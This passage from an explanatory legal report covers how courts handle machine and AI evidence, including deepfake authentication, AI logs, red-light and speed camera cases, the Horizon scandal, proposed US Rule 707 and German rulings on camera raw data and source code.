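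The second step is harder to satisfy than today's rule, which requires only enough evidence for a jury to accept the item as authentic. A witness who recognises a voice can provide that. According to the draft's explanatory note, such testimony would ordinarily be insufficient once the challenger had produced real evidence of fakery, since a good clone can fool someone who knows the speaker. In *Mendones*, the metadata, which listed the wrong phone, would probably have satisfied the first step. The plaintiffs would then have needed convincing evidence of where the video came from.

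Capra argues that judges need this higher standard because jurors will struggle to spot good fakes. Ed Cheng, another law professor, thinks the existing rules will be adequate because jurors will learn to trust recordings less and rely more on the people who present them. Capra replies that many fakes could deceive jurors before that happens. Cheng's approach would also hurt honest litigants, because jurors would trust their genuine recordings less too.

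The need for a new rule is hard to measure because judges can't report fakes that nobody noticed. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* describes a survey of 931 federal judges, most of whom would give little weight to an unsupported deepfake objection. Capra reports that 15 respondents had encountered deepfake issues and that a majority favoured a rule.

*Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (Overley, 2026) reported that the committee postponed action in May 2026 and planned an October symposium of litigators and technology specialists to consider whether Rules 707 and 901(c) were necessary. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" their work on AI rules. Rule 901(c) therefore remains a draft. Capra had calculated that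 it could take effect in December 2028 at the earliest if the committee approved it for public comment in May, so the postponement has ruled out that date.

Canada's judges have chosen non-binding guidance over a new rule. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, explains that under the council's guidance, judges should decide claims of fakery on the evidence in the case, not on the mere existence of deepfake technology.

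### What should the log of an AI system contain?

An unaltered file is not enough for someone else to check an AI system's output, so the log should also identify the exact version of the model. For example, Pangram's open and commercial detectors differ so much on human text that a record listing only "Pangram" would not identify which one was used.

The log should include every setting that could affect the result, such as thresholds and the starting value for any random numbers the program uses. The STRmix reruns in the California drug case showed how much a threshold alone can change a result. The log should also identify the exact input, because a detector may have received only part of an essay. A hash can identify the input file, but someone must also keep the file, since nobody can recover it from the hash.

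The record of the output should include the original score as well as the final label, and cover every run. Otherwise an operator could run a program several times and keep only the most useful result. If a person corrects a plate number or overrules a flag, the log should preserve the machine's original output and record who made the change, when and why. Even a complete log may not allow a rerun if the vendor has withdrawn the version of the model that was used, so the operator may need to arrange to keep access to it.

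Public bodies have the same problem when officials consult a chatbot. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) argue in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies effectively shield their decisions from oversight when they keep no records of these exchanges.

On 3 December, the US Department of Justice (2026) issued guidance on how prosecutors should assess compliance programmes at businesses that develop or use AI. According to *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026), prosecutors should consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of people's instructions, decisions, warnings and actions, and of what the AI system itself did. They should also ask whether independent staff could reconstruct an AI agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company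 could preserve evidence once an investigation began.

The memorandum doesn't require companies to keep logs. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, quotes its statement that it "creates no new legal obligations" and prescribes no record-keeping procedure. But prosecutors consider a company's controls when deciding whether to bring charges, so poor records could still hurt it. The memorandum doesn't give a driver or defendant any right to see a company's logs.

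The memorandum singles out zero data retention, under which an AI provider doesn't store a customer's prompts and outputs. Prosecutors are to ask whether the company's choice of this practice was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence. A company may have good privacy reasons for not letting its provider store the data, and it can still keep its own copies.

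## What must machine output satisfy before a court may rely on it?

An unaltered record can still contain a wrong measurement, so a court also has to decide whether to trust the machine that made it. The court can presume that the machine worked until somebody produces evidence that it didn't, or it can require the party relying on the machine to prove first that the machine is reliable. California applies limited presumptions to its red-light cameras, and England presumes that computers work. American federal courts require proof of reliability when an expert witness presents the output. A committee of judges and lawyers has spent three years considering whether to require the same proof when no expert presents it.

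### What did *People v. Goldsmith* decide?

On 13 March 2009 a red-light camera in Inglewood, California, recorded Carmen Goldsmith's car in three photographs and a 12-second video. The system printed its data on the photographs. In the first, the car was at or before the line, the light had been red for 0.27 seconds, and the speed was 53 mph. The second, taken 0.66 seconds later, showed the car inside the intersection. A traffic commissioner fined Goldsmith $436.

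In *People v. Goldsmith* (2014), the Supreme Court of California rejected Goldsmith's argument that the prosecution needed testimony from a technician at Redflex, the company that maintained the red-light camera system. The only witness was Dean Young, a police investigator who had learned how the system worked from city engineers and Redflex.

The prosecution relied partly on sections 1552 and 1553 of the state's Evidence Code, which presume that a printout accurately represents the data or images stored in a computer. If the other side introduces evidence that the printout is inaccurate or unreliable, the party offering the printout must prove its accuracy by a preponderance of the evidence. The court read these presumptions as establishing only that the computer correctly printed what it had stored, not that the camera had measured correctly.

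The rest came from Young's testimony and the images. The court reasoned that photographs of the car before and after the line, together with a video of the signal changing, were circumstantial evidence that the system was working. Such images allow some checks. For example, a car at 53 mph travels about 51 feet in 0.66 seconds, and an examiner could compare that with the distance the car moved between the two photographs.

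Goldsmith also objected that the printed data were hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered as proof that they are true. The court replied that only a person can make a statement under California law. For the same reason, she had no constitutional right to confront the camera as she would a human accuser.

The ruling left it to her lawyer to find any weakness in the system. When asked about calibration, Young said there was none. The court took him to mean only the electrical link between the camera and the signal, and noted that the defence had asked no further questions. Nobody asked him how the police supervised Redflex's maintenance either.

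### What happened when a driver's engineer timed the light?

Viktors Rekte received a ticket for turning right on a red light in Riverside, California, in October 2012. According to the camera's data, the yellow light had lasted 3.65 seconds, just over the 3.6 seconds the state required on that road. Rekte hired an engineer, who filmed the signal four times and measured 3.5 seconds, give or take 0.07, which was too short even at the top of that range. The city's witness didn't know whether anyone had checked the timing, and the city offered nothing to refute the engineer. The trial court convicted Rekte anyway and fined him $490.

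In *People v. Rekte* (2015), the California Court of Appeal reversed the conviction by two votes to one. The majority held that the engineer had rebutted the presumptions, so the city had to prove that its images were accurate. Because the city hadn't done so, the images were inadmissible, and without them there wasn't enough evidence to convict.

Justice King dissented, arguing that the length of the yellow light did not affect whether the photographs showed a car running a red light. The numbers support his argument. The light had been red for 0.96 seconds when Rekte was still about six feet behind the line. With a yellow light of the required length, it would still have been red for about 0.86 seconds. The camera recorded his speed as 15 mph, or 22 feet per second. If he had driven at that speed throughout, he would have been just over 100 feet from the line when the light turned yellow,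 with more than enough room to stop.

The majority replied that drivers can't stop safely when a yellow light is too short, but it didn't apply that point to Rekte's speed. Its reading of the presumptions is also hard to reconcile with *Goldsmith*, because the timing of a signal has nothing to do with whether a computer prints its data correctly. The engineer had good evidence that the signal broke the rules and much weaker evidence that the camera was wrong about the red light. Rekte won largely because only he brought an expert.

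### Why does England presume that computers work?

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 once required a party offering a computer record in an English criminal court to show first that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record's accuracy. This was often easy to show. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence about the shop's tills and held that a witness who knew how a computer was used need not be an expert.

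The Law Commission, the official body that recommends legal reforms, called for the repeal of section 69 in 1997. It thought that certifying every part of a complex system was becoming impractical, and that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by wrong data entry. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, with effect from April 2000. Courts then returned to an older common-law presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. If a defendant produces such evidence, the prosecution must prove that the machine was reliable.

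At about the same time, the Post Office was installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters ran many of these branches as independent businesses, and the Post Office held them responsible for missing money. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often demanded repayment and prosecuted them for theft or false accounting. More than 900 people were convicted in cases linked to Horizon, most of them prosecuted by the Post Office itself. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) also prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters over benefits fraud, with the Post Office's support.

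In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had created false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. Horizon's errors didn't fit the Law Commission's assumption, because false shortfalls looked just like real ones and many didn't result from anything a subpostmaster had typed.

The presumption was only part of the cause. Many subpostmasters pleaded guilty, so no court tested the data against them. The Court of Appeal's main criticism was that the Post Office had failed to investigate or disclose serious problems with Horizon. But the presumption made that failure more damaging, because a defendant needed evidence of a fault to displace the presumption, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held the fault records. Section 69 might not have prevented the convictions either, because it allowed a store detective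 to vouch for a till, and a Post Office employee might well have vouched for Horizon in the same way.

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on whether to change the presumption. It proposed to focus on evidence that software generates and exclude records that a device merely captures, such as text messages and digital photographs. The call closed on 15 April 2025. That summer the ministry was still considering the responses, and the presumption remained in force.

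Capturing and generating would be hard to distinguish for the devices in many traffic disputes. A speed camera captures a photograph, but software computes the speed printed on it, just as software computes the speeds in a car's log. If a reform covered only the camera's photograph or only the car's computer, courts could test one piece of evidence while presuming that the evidence contradicting it is correct.

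### What do Rule 702 and the *Daubert* test require?

Rule 702 governs expert testimony in American federal courts. The party offering an expert must show that it is more likely than not that:

1. the expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury;
2. the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
3. it comes from reliable principles and methods; and
4. the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

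Much of this comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court case about whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. The Court told judges to consider whether a method has been tested and peer reviewed, how often it produces errors, whether standards control its use, and whether scientists in the field generally accept it. No single factor is decisive. Some state courts still focus on general acceptance, which is why that question mattered in New York's *Hillary* case.

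A federal appeals court applied the factors to STRmix in *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021). The program had given a likelihood ratio of 49 million in favour of a man's DNA being on a gun, although it attributed only about 7% of the DNA in the mixture to him. The trial judge excluded the result, but the appeals court reversed. It noted that researchers had tested the program and published many studies of it, that laboratories used it widely, and that in one study the program had excluded known non-contributors about 99% of the time.

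An overall error rate like that helps show that the method is reliable, but not that it worked on a particular faint sample. The fourth requirement addresses this gap, at least in principle. The Virginia comparison of TrueAllele and STRmix shows why the requirement matters, since the programs' results agreed for most samples but diverged when a person had left very little DNA.

Rule 702 also doesn't require a judge to choose between contradictory experts. An official note from 2000 says that finding one expert reliable doesn't make a contradictory expert unreliable, and that the rule allows competing methods in the same field. Two DNA programs could therefore both satisfy the rule, even if their results in the case can't both be right.

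### What gap was Rule 707 meant to close?

Rule 702 applies to witnesses who testify as experts. If an expert uses an AI program to reach a conclusion, the judge can examine the program's reliability. Furman explains that it is much less clear whether the judge can do so if a party offers the output with only a written certificate, or through someone who ran the program without knowing how it works. He gives the example of a facial recognition match. A party with a weak program might therefore have a better chance of getting its output admitted if it doesn't call an expert.

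The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which Furman chairs, published a proposed Rule 707 in August 2025. The rule would apply when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert and it would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it. The court could then admit the evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

The law firm Baker Botts counts more than 70 written comments on the proposal. The committee's minutes record 59 by the deadline. Only three of those supported the rule without qualification, while 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

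Critics disagreed about whether the gap had caused any trouble. The Department of Justice said it would rather have no Rule 707. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, told the committee that parties were not yet offering AI evidence without experts, and that judges could demand an expert under their existing power to control how parties present evidence. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender from Idaho, replied that defenders were already seeing such evidence. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association also thought the problem already existed, especially in criminal cases.

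Owens gave the example of Cellebrite, whose tools copy data from phones. A plain copy of a phone may need no expert, she said, but a program that analyses the copy to infer relationships between people does an expert's work. Roth, who also advised the committee, pointed out that under current rules a judge could admit such analysis through an ordinary witness without applying Rule 702. Even if this is still rare, the Justice Department's answer depends on each judge noticing the problem and choosing to act.

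Other critics feared that the rule, by setting out conditions for admitting machine output without an expert, might encourage parties to leave the expert out. WLF's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) supported the aim of keeping unreliable AI evidence from juries, but warned that the text would let in more of it. The American College of Trial Lawyers, by contrast, endorsed the rule in February 2026. Its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* argues that AI output often functions like expert testimony, so parties shouldn't be able to use it to avoid the scrutiny that human experts face.

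Testimony in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) also urged the committee to write standards for machines instead of reusing wording designed for human experts. The committee was concerned that a judge might then have to apply one set of standards to a program and another to the expert who used it.

### What did the May 2026 redraft change?

The committee considered three new versions. One always required an expert to establish that the output was reliable, and another also required an expert at the trial itself, where the other side could cross-examine. Members preferred a compromise that ordinarily requires an expert but allows exceptions:

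| | Proposal of August 2025 | Redraft of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Output covered | "Machine-generated" evidence | "Artificial intelligence" |
| Standard | Refers to Rule 702's requirements | Writes the requirements into the rule |
| Expert | Not required | Ordinarily required to show reliability |
| Exemption | Simple scientific instruments | Facts that courts accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps |
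| Notice to the other side | Mentioned only in the explanatory note | Required by the rule |

An expert is required except in unusual cases where other proof is convincing, such as validation studies showing a low error rate. Roth read the draft as sometimes allowing an expert to explain the system in a written statement instead of testifying.

Under the redraft's explanatory note, judges should consider whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar conditions, and whether independent evaluators have had access to it. They should also consider what records the system keeps and whether someone can reproduce the output. If a drowsiness detector mistakes naturally drooping eyes for fatigue, for example, its training data probably don't adequately represent people with such eyes.

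A judge should usually exclude a machine's result if nobody can explain how the system reached it. A party could still get the result admitted by having an expert describe the system's training and show that its error rate is low. This exception is sensible because a well-tested system that nobody can fully explain may be more reliable than a simple, untested one.

The note also says that the other side can't cross-examine a program but might discredit its admitted output with earlier inconsistent outputs or with evidence that directly contradicts it. A second machine's reading could serve that purpose. The note suggests telling jurors that machines make errors and not to assume output is reliable just because a machine produced it.

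### Has the committee abandoned the rule?

After the committee postponed action in May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. The Judicial Conference's *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026), issued in August, included two other evidence rules but not Rule 707.

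The committee scheduled its autumn meeting, which was to include the planned symposium, for 15 October in Boston, according to PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*. Law360 reported that officials were moving towards shelving the AI project. It cited worries about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rule-making and the difficulty of defining AI. This does not formally end the project, but the rule is plainly further from adoption than it was in 2025.

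One of the two rules that did go out for comment, an amendment to Rule 104, would state that a party must prove, by a preponderance of the evidence, the facts that make its evidence admissible, unless another rule provides otherwise. This would clarify how much proof a judge should demand, but it wouldn't require proof that an AI system is reliable when no expert presents its output.

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes using the hearsay rules instead (abstract reproduced in Solum 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*). Bellin points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. If the officer had heard the same thing from a bystander, it would usually be inadmissible hearsay. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to AI statements and use the existing exceptions to decide which ones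 to admit.

This would reverse *Goldsmith*'s reasoning for AI, though not necessarily for an ordinary camera. Furman's committee doubts that hearsay law fits, because the main remedy for hearsay is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and a program can't be cross-examined. Bellin's proposal would stop witnesses from casually repeating what a chatbot wrote. It would help less with two validated DNA programs, because the hard question is how each one handled the sample.

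### Do these rules treat both sides' machines alike?

If the camera's reading of 74 km/h and the car log's reading of 57 km/h come from the same moment, they can't both be right. Each is evidence against the other, so a court can't settle the case by presuming that every machine works. The prosecution has to prove that the camera was correct.

A court makes a mistake if it presumes the camera is accurate and then rejects the log because the two conflict. The U.S. Supreme Court addressed a similar mistake in *Holmes v. South Carolina* (2006). Because the prosecution's forensic evidence was strong, a state rule had barred a murder defendant from presenting evidence that someone else was guilty. The Court unanimously held the rule unconstitutional, reasoning that the strength of one side's evidence doesn't show that the other side's is weak.

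California's presumptions apply to a printout no matter which party offers it, so a driver can use them to show that a printed GPS log matches the data in the tracker. But they don't establish that the tracker measured correctly. A police officer who works with the cameras every day will usually find it easier to prove that a device measured correctly than a driver with a phone app will.

The redraft of Rule 707 would also apply to both sides, but its effect would depend on the kind of machine each used. Suppose a driver disputes a radar reading with an AI program that estimates speed from dashcam video. The rule probably would not cover the radar, but the driver would ordinarily need an expert. If instead an AI camera flags a driver for holding a phone, and the driver produces an ordinary log showing that the phone was locked, the prosecution, not the driver, would ordinarily need the expert.

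Equal standards can still be unfair to a criminal defendant. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40% chance that the dashcam program is reliable. The judge must exclude its output because the driver hasn't shown that the program is more likely than not reliable. Yet a 40% chance that the driver was within the limit would be far too high for a conviction. Rule 702 already has this effect on defence experts. A better rule would make the prosecution prove its machine's reliability but admit the output of a defendant's device if a reasonable jury could believe it. There is less reason for such a difference in a civil case, where both sides share the risk of error more equally.

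### What if only one side can afford an expert?

Goldsmith argued that people in traffic court almost always represent themselves and can't spend thousands of dollars on experts. The Supreme Court of California answered that they have the same rights as people charged with more serious offences to demand documents, call witnesses and cross-examine. Those rights help, but a driver who obtains a maintenance log may still need an expert to interpret it. If the expert charges $3,000 and the fine is $436, the driver would lose money by hiring one even if it guaranteed an acquittal.

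A presumption is therefore most likely to protect a faulty machine when the penalty is small, because few people will pay to challenge the machine's evidence. A larger sum doesn't guarantee an effective challenge. In 2007 the Post Office won a civil claim against a subpostmaster, Lee Castleton, over a shortfall of about £25,000. Castleton represented himself against the Post Office's lawyers, and the judge accepted that Horizon had been working properly. The order to pay the Post Office's legal costs, about £321,000, bankrupted him.

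If proof must come first, the initial cost shifts to the party that uses the machine. A public agency can reuse the same evidence across cases, so a $100,000 validation study adds $10 to each of 10,000 tickets. A driver with a single case can't spread the cost, so an expert requirement that puts little burden on the police could keep the driver's own AI evidence out of court. The redraft's exception for validated systems would help mainly with products that someone has already paid to test, which police forces are more likely than drivers to own.

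Federal judges can appoint a neutral expert, and public funds can pay for a defence expert when a federal criminal defendant can't afford one. Such help seldom reaches people contesting traffic tickets. Roth raised a related problem with the redraft's notice requirement, since defendants may not learn until trial that they need an expert. She recommended letting judges excuse late notice for good cause.

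## How much of the machine's data and code may the other side examine?

German courts trust an approved speed camera until the driver points to a specific reason to doubt it. But some approved cameras delete the data that might reveal such a reason, so an expert can do little to help the driver. The courts have argued about this problem for years.

### What is a standardised measurement procedure?

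In 1997 Germany's Federal Court of Justice defined a standardised measurement procedure as a technical method with fixed conditions and steps, so that the same circumstances should produce the same result. Courts usually put a speed camera in this category if the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB), the national metrology institute, has approved its design. The camera must also have a valid calibration, and the police must have followed the manual.

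A judge can then convict without asking how the camera works. The judgment need only give the method, the speed and the tolerance that the court subtracted, usually 3 km/h for readings up to 100 km/h and 3% above that. A reading of 74 km/h therefore counts as 71. The judge has to investigate further only if there are concrete signs of an error, and a driver's mere claim that the camera malfunctioned doesn't count as one. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2023) accepts this shortcut because speeding cases are numerous and a fine is less serious than a criminal punishment.

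According to a judgment of Saarland's constitutional court (Verfassungsgerichtshof des Saarlandes, 2019), the president of the state's higher regional court listed some signs that would count against a speed measurement, including an implausible speed, several vehicles in the measurement and a breach of the manual. A driver could even testify to having checked the speedometer right after the flash. By that reasoning, a car's log showing 57 km/h at the same moment should count too, since it is better evidence than a driver's memory. Drivers without a log have to look for errors in the camera's own data.

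### Can a court use a reading if the camera saved no raw data?

In June 2016 a TraffiStar S350, a Jenoptik laser scanner, recorded a driver in the Saarland town of Friedrichsthal at 27 km/h over the limit. He was fined €100. He admitted driving but disputed the measurement. His expert reported that the saved file didn't allow anything close to an independent check of the speed. The camera had not kept its raw measurement data, the individual sensor values behind the result. The local court refused to appoint an expert.

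When the case reached the Verfassungsgerichtshof des Saarlandes, PTB's Alexander Ratschko testified that the institute had made 21,121 measurements with this type of camera at its reference sites, and that these confirmed the camera stayed within the error limits. PTB also told the court that the camera makes more than 100 speed measurements of each car and reports a result only if they are consistent. PTB argued that even with every data point, an outsider could check only whether the software had done a simple calculation correctly.

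That is a strong test record, but it can't rule out rare errors. Even if none of 21,121 measurements is wrong, the true error rate could be as high as about 1 in 7,000 at 95% confidence, and that limit holds only for conditions like those of the tests. Two other experts, Johannes Priester and Andreas Schütze, raised the problem of untested conditions, such as new vehicle technology that might interfere with the laser. They said that raw data could reveal irregularities in a particular measurement, and that an expert with data from several measurements could build a model to check them without knowing the manufacturer's secret algorithm.

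Storage was technically possible, since earlier software for the same camera had saved the position and time of the first and last data points. Experts used these to estimate the speed, but PTB considered the estimates worthless. The newest version of the software saved the positions but not the times.

The court ruled for the driver in July 2019 because, if the trial court need not check a measurement and the driver can't, nobody checks it. It compared the camera to a laboratory that destroys a blood sample straight after analysing it, which no court would accept. Inspecting the camera later would show only whether it worked on the day of the inspection. A reading is therefore unusable in Saarland if the driver disputes it and objects that the camera saved no raw data, even if the driver can't say what went wrong. The judgment didn't question PTB's care or the camera's status as a standardised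 procedure, and it doesn't bind courts in other states.

### Which existing records may the defence see?

In November 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) considered the case of a driver who had asked for records that were not in the case file, including the camera's maintenance history and raw data (2 BvR 1616/18). The lower courts had refused because they saw no need for the records.

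The constitutional court held that the defence can have a right to search a record for errors even if a judge does not need the record to convict, and even if the chance of finding an error is only theoretical. The request has to be specific, concern the alleged offence and be recognisably relevant to the defence. The right covers only records that the authority already has.

Such requests can be for ordinary documents rather than technical data. In February 2022, a local court returned a case to the authority because the defence still lacked the camera's manual, the plan of the road signs and the operator's training certificate, according to a decision of the Oberlandesgericht Bremen.

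### Was the displayed speed 11 km/h too high?

The distinction between what a court needs and what the defence may see decided a case in Baden-Württemberg. In September 2016 a PoliScan Speed, another laser scanner, measured a car at 170 km/h where the limit was 120. After the tolerance was deducted, the driver was 44 km/h over the limit and received a €160 fine and a one-month driving ban. A private expert examined the saved data and concluded that the displayed speed was 11 km/h too high.

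The local court in Mannheim appointed its own expert, who found nearly the same gap. He calculated a speed of 159 km/h from the saved data, 10.44 km/h below the displayed speed. But he saw no sign of a fault, and attributed the gap to differences in where the laser had hit the car and to changes in the car's speed. He called the choice between the two figures a legal question. The court chose the camera's figure because it was an average of 126 measurements, and convicted the driver.

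The choice probably decided whether he lost his licence for a month. At the time, a ban outside towns ordinarily started at 41 km/h over the limit. At 159 km/h, he would have been only 39 km/h over, even before the tolerance was deducted.

PTB's *Wie verlässlich ist der nachträgliche Schätzwert („Plausibilisierung“) bei der amtlichen Geschwindigkeitsüberwachung?* (2018) explains why the camera's figure is normally better. A laser scanner measures the distance to a car many times and fits a straight line through the points, and the slope of the line gives the speed. An outside expert with only the first and last points has to draw the line through those two, so any error in either one directly affects the result. If the errors are random, the two-point estimate varies more than the camera's figure by a factor of

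F = √(N(N + 1) / (6(N − 1)))

where N is the number of points. For 126 points, F is about 4.6.

However, random errors are a poor explanation for the Mannheim gap. PTB also tested a laser scanner on 798 vehicles on a motorway. On average, the two-point estimates were 1.74% below the reference speed, with a standard deviation of 0.52%. The Mannheim gap was about 6% of the displayed speed, more than eight standard deviations from that average. The test may have involved a different camera and different conditions, so the comparison doesn't prove that the PoliScan was faulty.

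The court expert's explanation could account for the gap. Suppose the laser first hit the number plate and then moved to a point near the windscreen. Over a measuring distance of 30 metres, a shift of just under two metres would make the two-point estimate 6% too low. The 126 individual measurements might show whether the laser shifted this way and whether that also distorted the camera's average. The driver had asked for these measurements, and the Mannheim court had refused.

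In January 2023 the state's constitutional court, the Verfassungsgerichtshof für das Land Baden-Württemberg (2023), overturned the conviction on a narrower ground. The camera's operator and the court expert had both mentioned repairs to a lens and a network cable, which they thought did not affect the calibration. The court held that the driver was entitled to see the repair records and have his own expert judge whether the repairs mattered. It sent the case back to Mannheim without deciding whether he should also get the 126 measurements, or whether the displayed speed was wrong.

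### Does the state have to save data for the defence?

The 2020 decision left a gap, because a driver can't inspect data that the camera has deleted. The Bundesverfassungsgericht considered this in June 2023, in case 2 BvR 1167/20. A driver had been fined €105 for exceeding the limit by 22 km/h, on the evidence of a Leivtec XV3, which measures speed with infrared pulses. He said that earlier versions of its software had saved many individual values, but an update had stopped this. He argued that the authorities shouldn't be able to defeat his right of access by using a camera that deletes the evidence.

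The constitutional court declined to hear the complaint. It said the right to see existing records doesn't automatically create a duty to produce or preserve new ones, and the driver hadn't properly explained why the constitution should require this. It noted that higher courts almost unanimously rejected such a duty, with Saarland the exception, and that experts disagreed about whether raw data would help. In practice, the decision lets courts outside Saarland keep convicting on readings from cameras that delete their data, and the defence has less to request when a camera saves less. The court did not rule that the state may always use such cameras.

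Germany's federal prosecutor had told the court that there was no agreed definition of raw measurement data, that few experts could analyse it, and that disputes about it could overload the system of fines. He also argued that legislators, not judges, should decide what cameras must record. Legislators could write a clearer rule, and storage space would not be an obstacle. Saving a time, a distance and an angle for each of 126 measurements takes about 3 kilobytes, far less than the photograph of the car.

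In March 2025, North Rhine-Westphalia's constitutional court left the dispute undecided. It dismissed a complaint about a TraffiStar reading because the driver had not told the appeal court that the trial court had violated his right to be heard (Verfassungsgerichtshof für das Land Nordrhein-Westfalen, 2025). In another case, a Leivtec XV3 had recorded a driver at 55 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. A court-appointed expert couldn't confirm that speed within the error limits and said a full check was impossible without the raw data. The local court convicted the driver anyway, reasoning in part that the defence couldn't explain what it would do with the data. The constitutional court dismissed this complaint on the same procedural ground (Verfassungsgerichtshof für das Land Nordrhein-Westfalen, 2025).

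### Can readings of other cars reveal an error?

Some drivers also ask for every reading the camera took on the day of the alleged offence. An expert might search them for signs that the camera was unreliable, such as a tractor recorded at 100 km/h.

PTB rejects this idea in *Der Erkenntniswert von Statistikdatei, gesamter Messreihe und Annullationsrate in der amtlichen Geschwindigkeitsüberwachung* (2023). Each reading concerns a different vehicle, so one car's speed doesn't show how fast another was going. The institute compares the camera to a petrol pump, where the amounts other customers bought don't show whether your own bill is right. An unusually high reading may come from an unusually fast driver, and some tractors can do 100 km/h. Releasing the readings would also expose other drivers' faces and number plates. If someone suspects a defect in a particular camera, PTB recommends an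 official inspection. It says that only comparison with an independent reference can reveal a design fault, and that its approval tests include such a comparison.

The argument is convincing for the final speeds, because an error of 5 km/h would not be visible in a list of cars travelling at 50 to 90 km/h. It is less convincing for the other data in the files. The private expert in the Mannheim case reported that the measuring range was outside the approved limits in 305 of 520 files. The court's expert still found nothing wrong with the driver's measurement, but that pattern would at least be a reason to ask whether the camera was operating as PTB had approved it.

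The larger problem is a design fault that the approval tests miss, like the one in the Leivtec XV3 camera. Inspecting one camera probably won't reveal such a fault, because the camera works as its maker intended.

### How did experts find the fault in the Leivtec XV3?

PTB first approved the XV3 in 2009. In October 2020 it disclosed that it had received reports of excessive errors and had so far been unable to reproduce them. PTB's *Zwischenstand im Zusammenhang mit mutmaßlichen Messwertabweichungen beim Geschwindigkeitsüberwachungsgerät Leivtec XV3* (2020, updated until May 2021) reports that PTB then reproduced the errors and, in December 2020, approved a revised manual that ruled out the known ones. It also reports that in March 2021 PTB learned of new tests in which the camera had made excessive errors even when the operator followed the revised manual.

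Private experts had found the errors by comparing the camera with independent measuring devices. PTB's *Abschlussstand im Zusammenhang mit unzulässigen Messwertabweichungen beim Geschwindigkeitsüberwachungsgerät Leivtec XV3* (2021) acknowledges that many thousands of vehicle passes in the approval tests had produced no excessive errors. Even with specially prepared cars, PTB needed well over a thousand passes to find a combination that sometimes produced them. The largest errors in its own tests made cars seem up to 5.29 km/h slower than they were, which favours the driver. Some errors in the private tests went against the driver.

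The cause was what the experts called a step effect, in which the infrared beam moves between parts of a car that are at different distances from the camera, and the camera counts some of the difference as movement. If the speed is calculated simply from the first and last points, a half-metre step changes it by 5% over a measuring distance of 10 metres and by 2.5% over 20 metres. This fits PTB's finding that the measuring distance was under 12.2 metres in every faulty case.

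The camera saved additional data with each reading, including the measuring distance. PTB warned in a 2023 paper that it hadn't tested such data and couldn't vouch for their reliability, yet it had used them in 2021 to describe the faulty readings. Once experts had identified the fault, a driver could look up the measuring distance in the file and see whether the reading was at risk. PTB was right that finding a design fault takes an independent reference, but its own approval tests had used one and still missed the fault. It is plausible but unproven that raw data would have exposed the errors sooner, as the driver in the 2023 constitutional case claimed.

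German courts reacted quickly. In August 2021 Bavaria's highest regional court (BayObLG) overturned a conviction and sent the case back for an expert to check the Leivtec XV3 speed reading. The court concluded in *Gegenwärtig nicht standardisierte Geschwindigkeitsmessungen bei Einsatz des Messgeräts ‚Leivtec XV3‘* (2021) that the XV3 no longer counted as a standardised procedure, as courts in Stuttgart, Celle and Oldenburg already had. After a Koblenz court agreed in December, IWW's *Messung mit Leivtec XV3 und toleranzwert beim Nachfahren* named Schleswig as the only higher regional court that still disagreed.

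A driver's own device can also serve as an independent reference. The approval tests compared the XV3 with other instruments on a test road, but a good GPS log would provide a comparison for the disputed measurement itself.

### What can an expert learn from source code?

Raw data help to check a single result, while source code (the program's human-readable instructions) can reveal errors that affect many results. Vendors often refuse to release the code because competitors could copy it. A court can reduce that risk with a protective order, which lets named experts examine the code but forbids them to share it.

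The review that listed 19,500 alleged errors in the Alcotest 7110 breath tester was part of *State v. Chun*, which the New Jersey Supreme Court decided in 2008. Before ruling, the court had outside software companies examine the code, and they found at least one serious fault. The device normally takes two breath samples, and a third if the first two differ too much. When it took a third, the program could try to store more data than it had set aside room for, a fault called a buffer overflow, and this could make the reported result wrong. The court ordered the state to have the fault corrected.

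Ordinary testing could easily have missed that fault, because the faulty instructions didn't run when the first two samples agreed. A reviewer who reads the code can find such rarely used parts and design tests for them.

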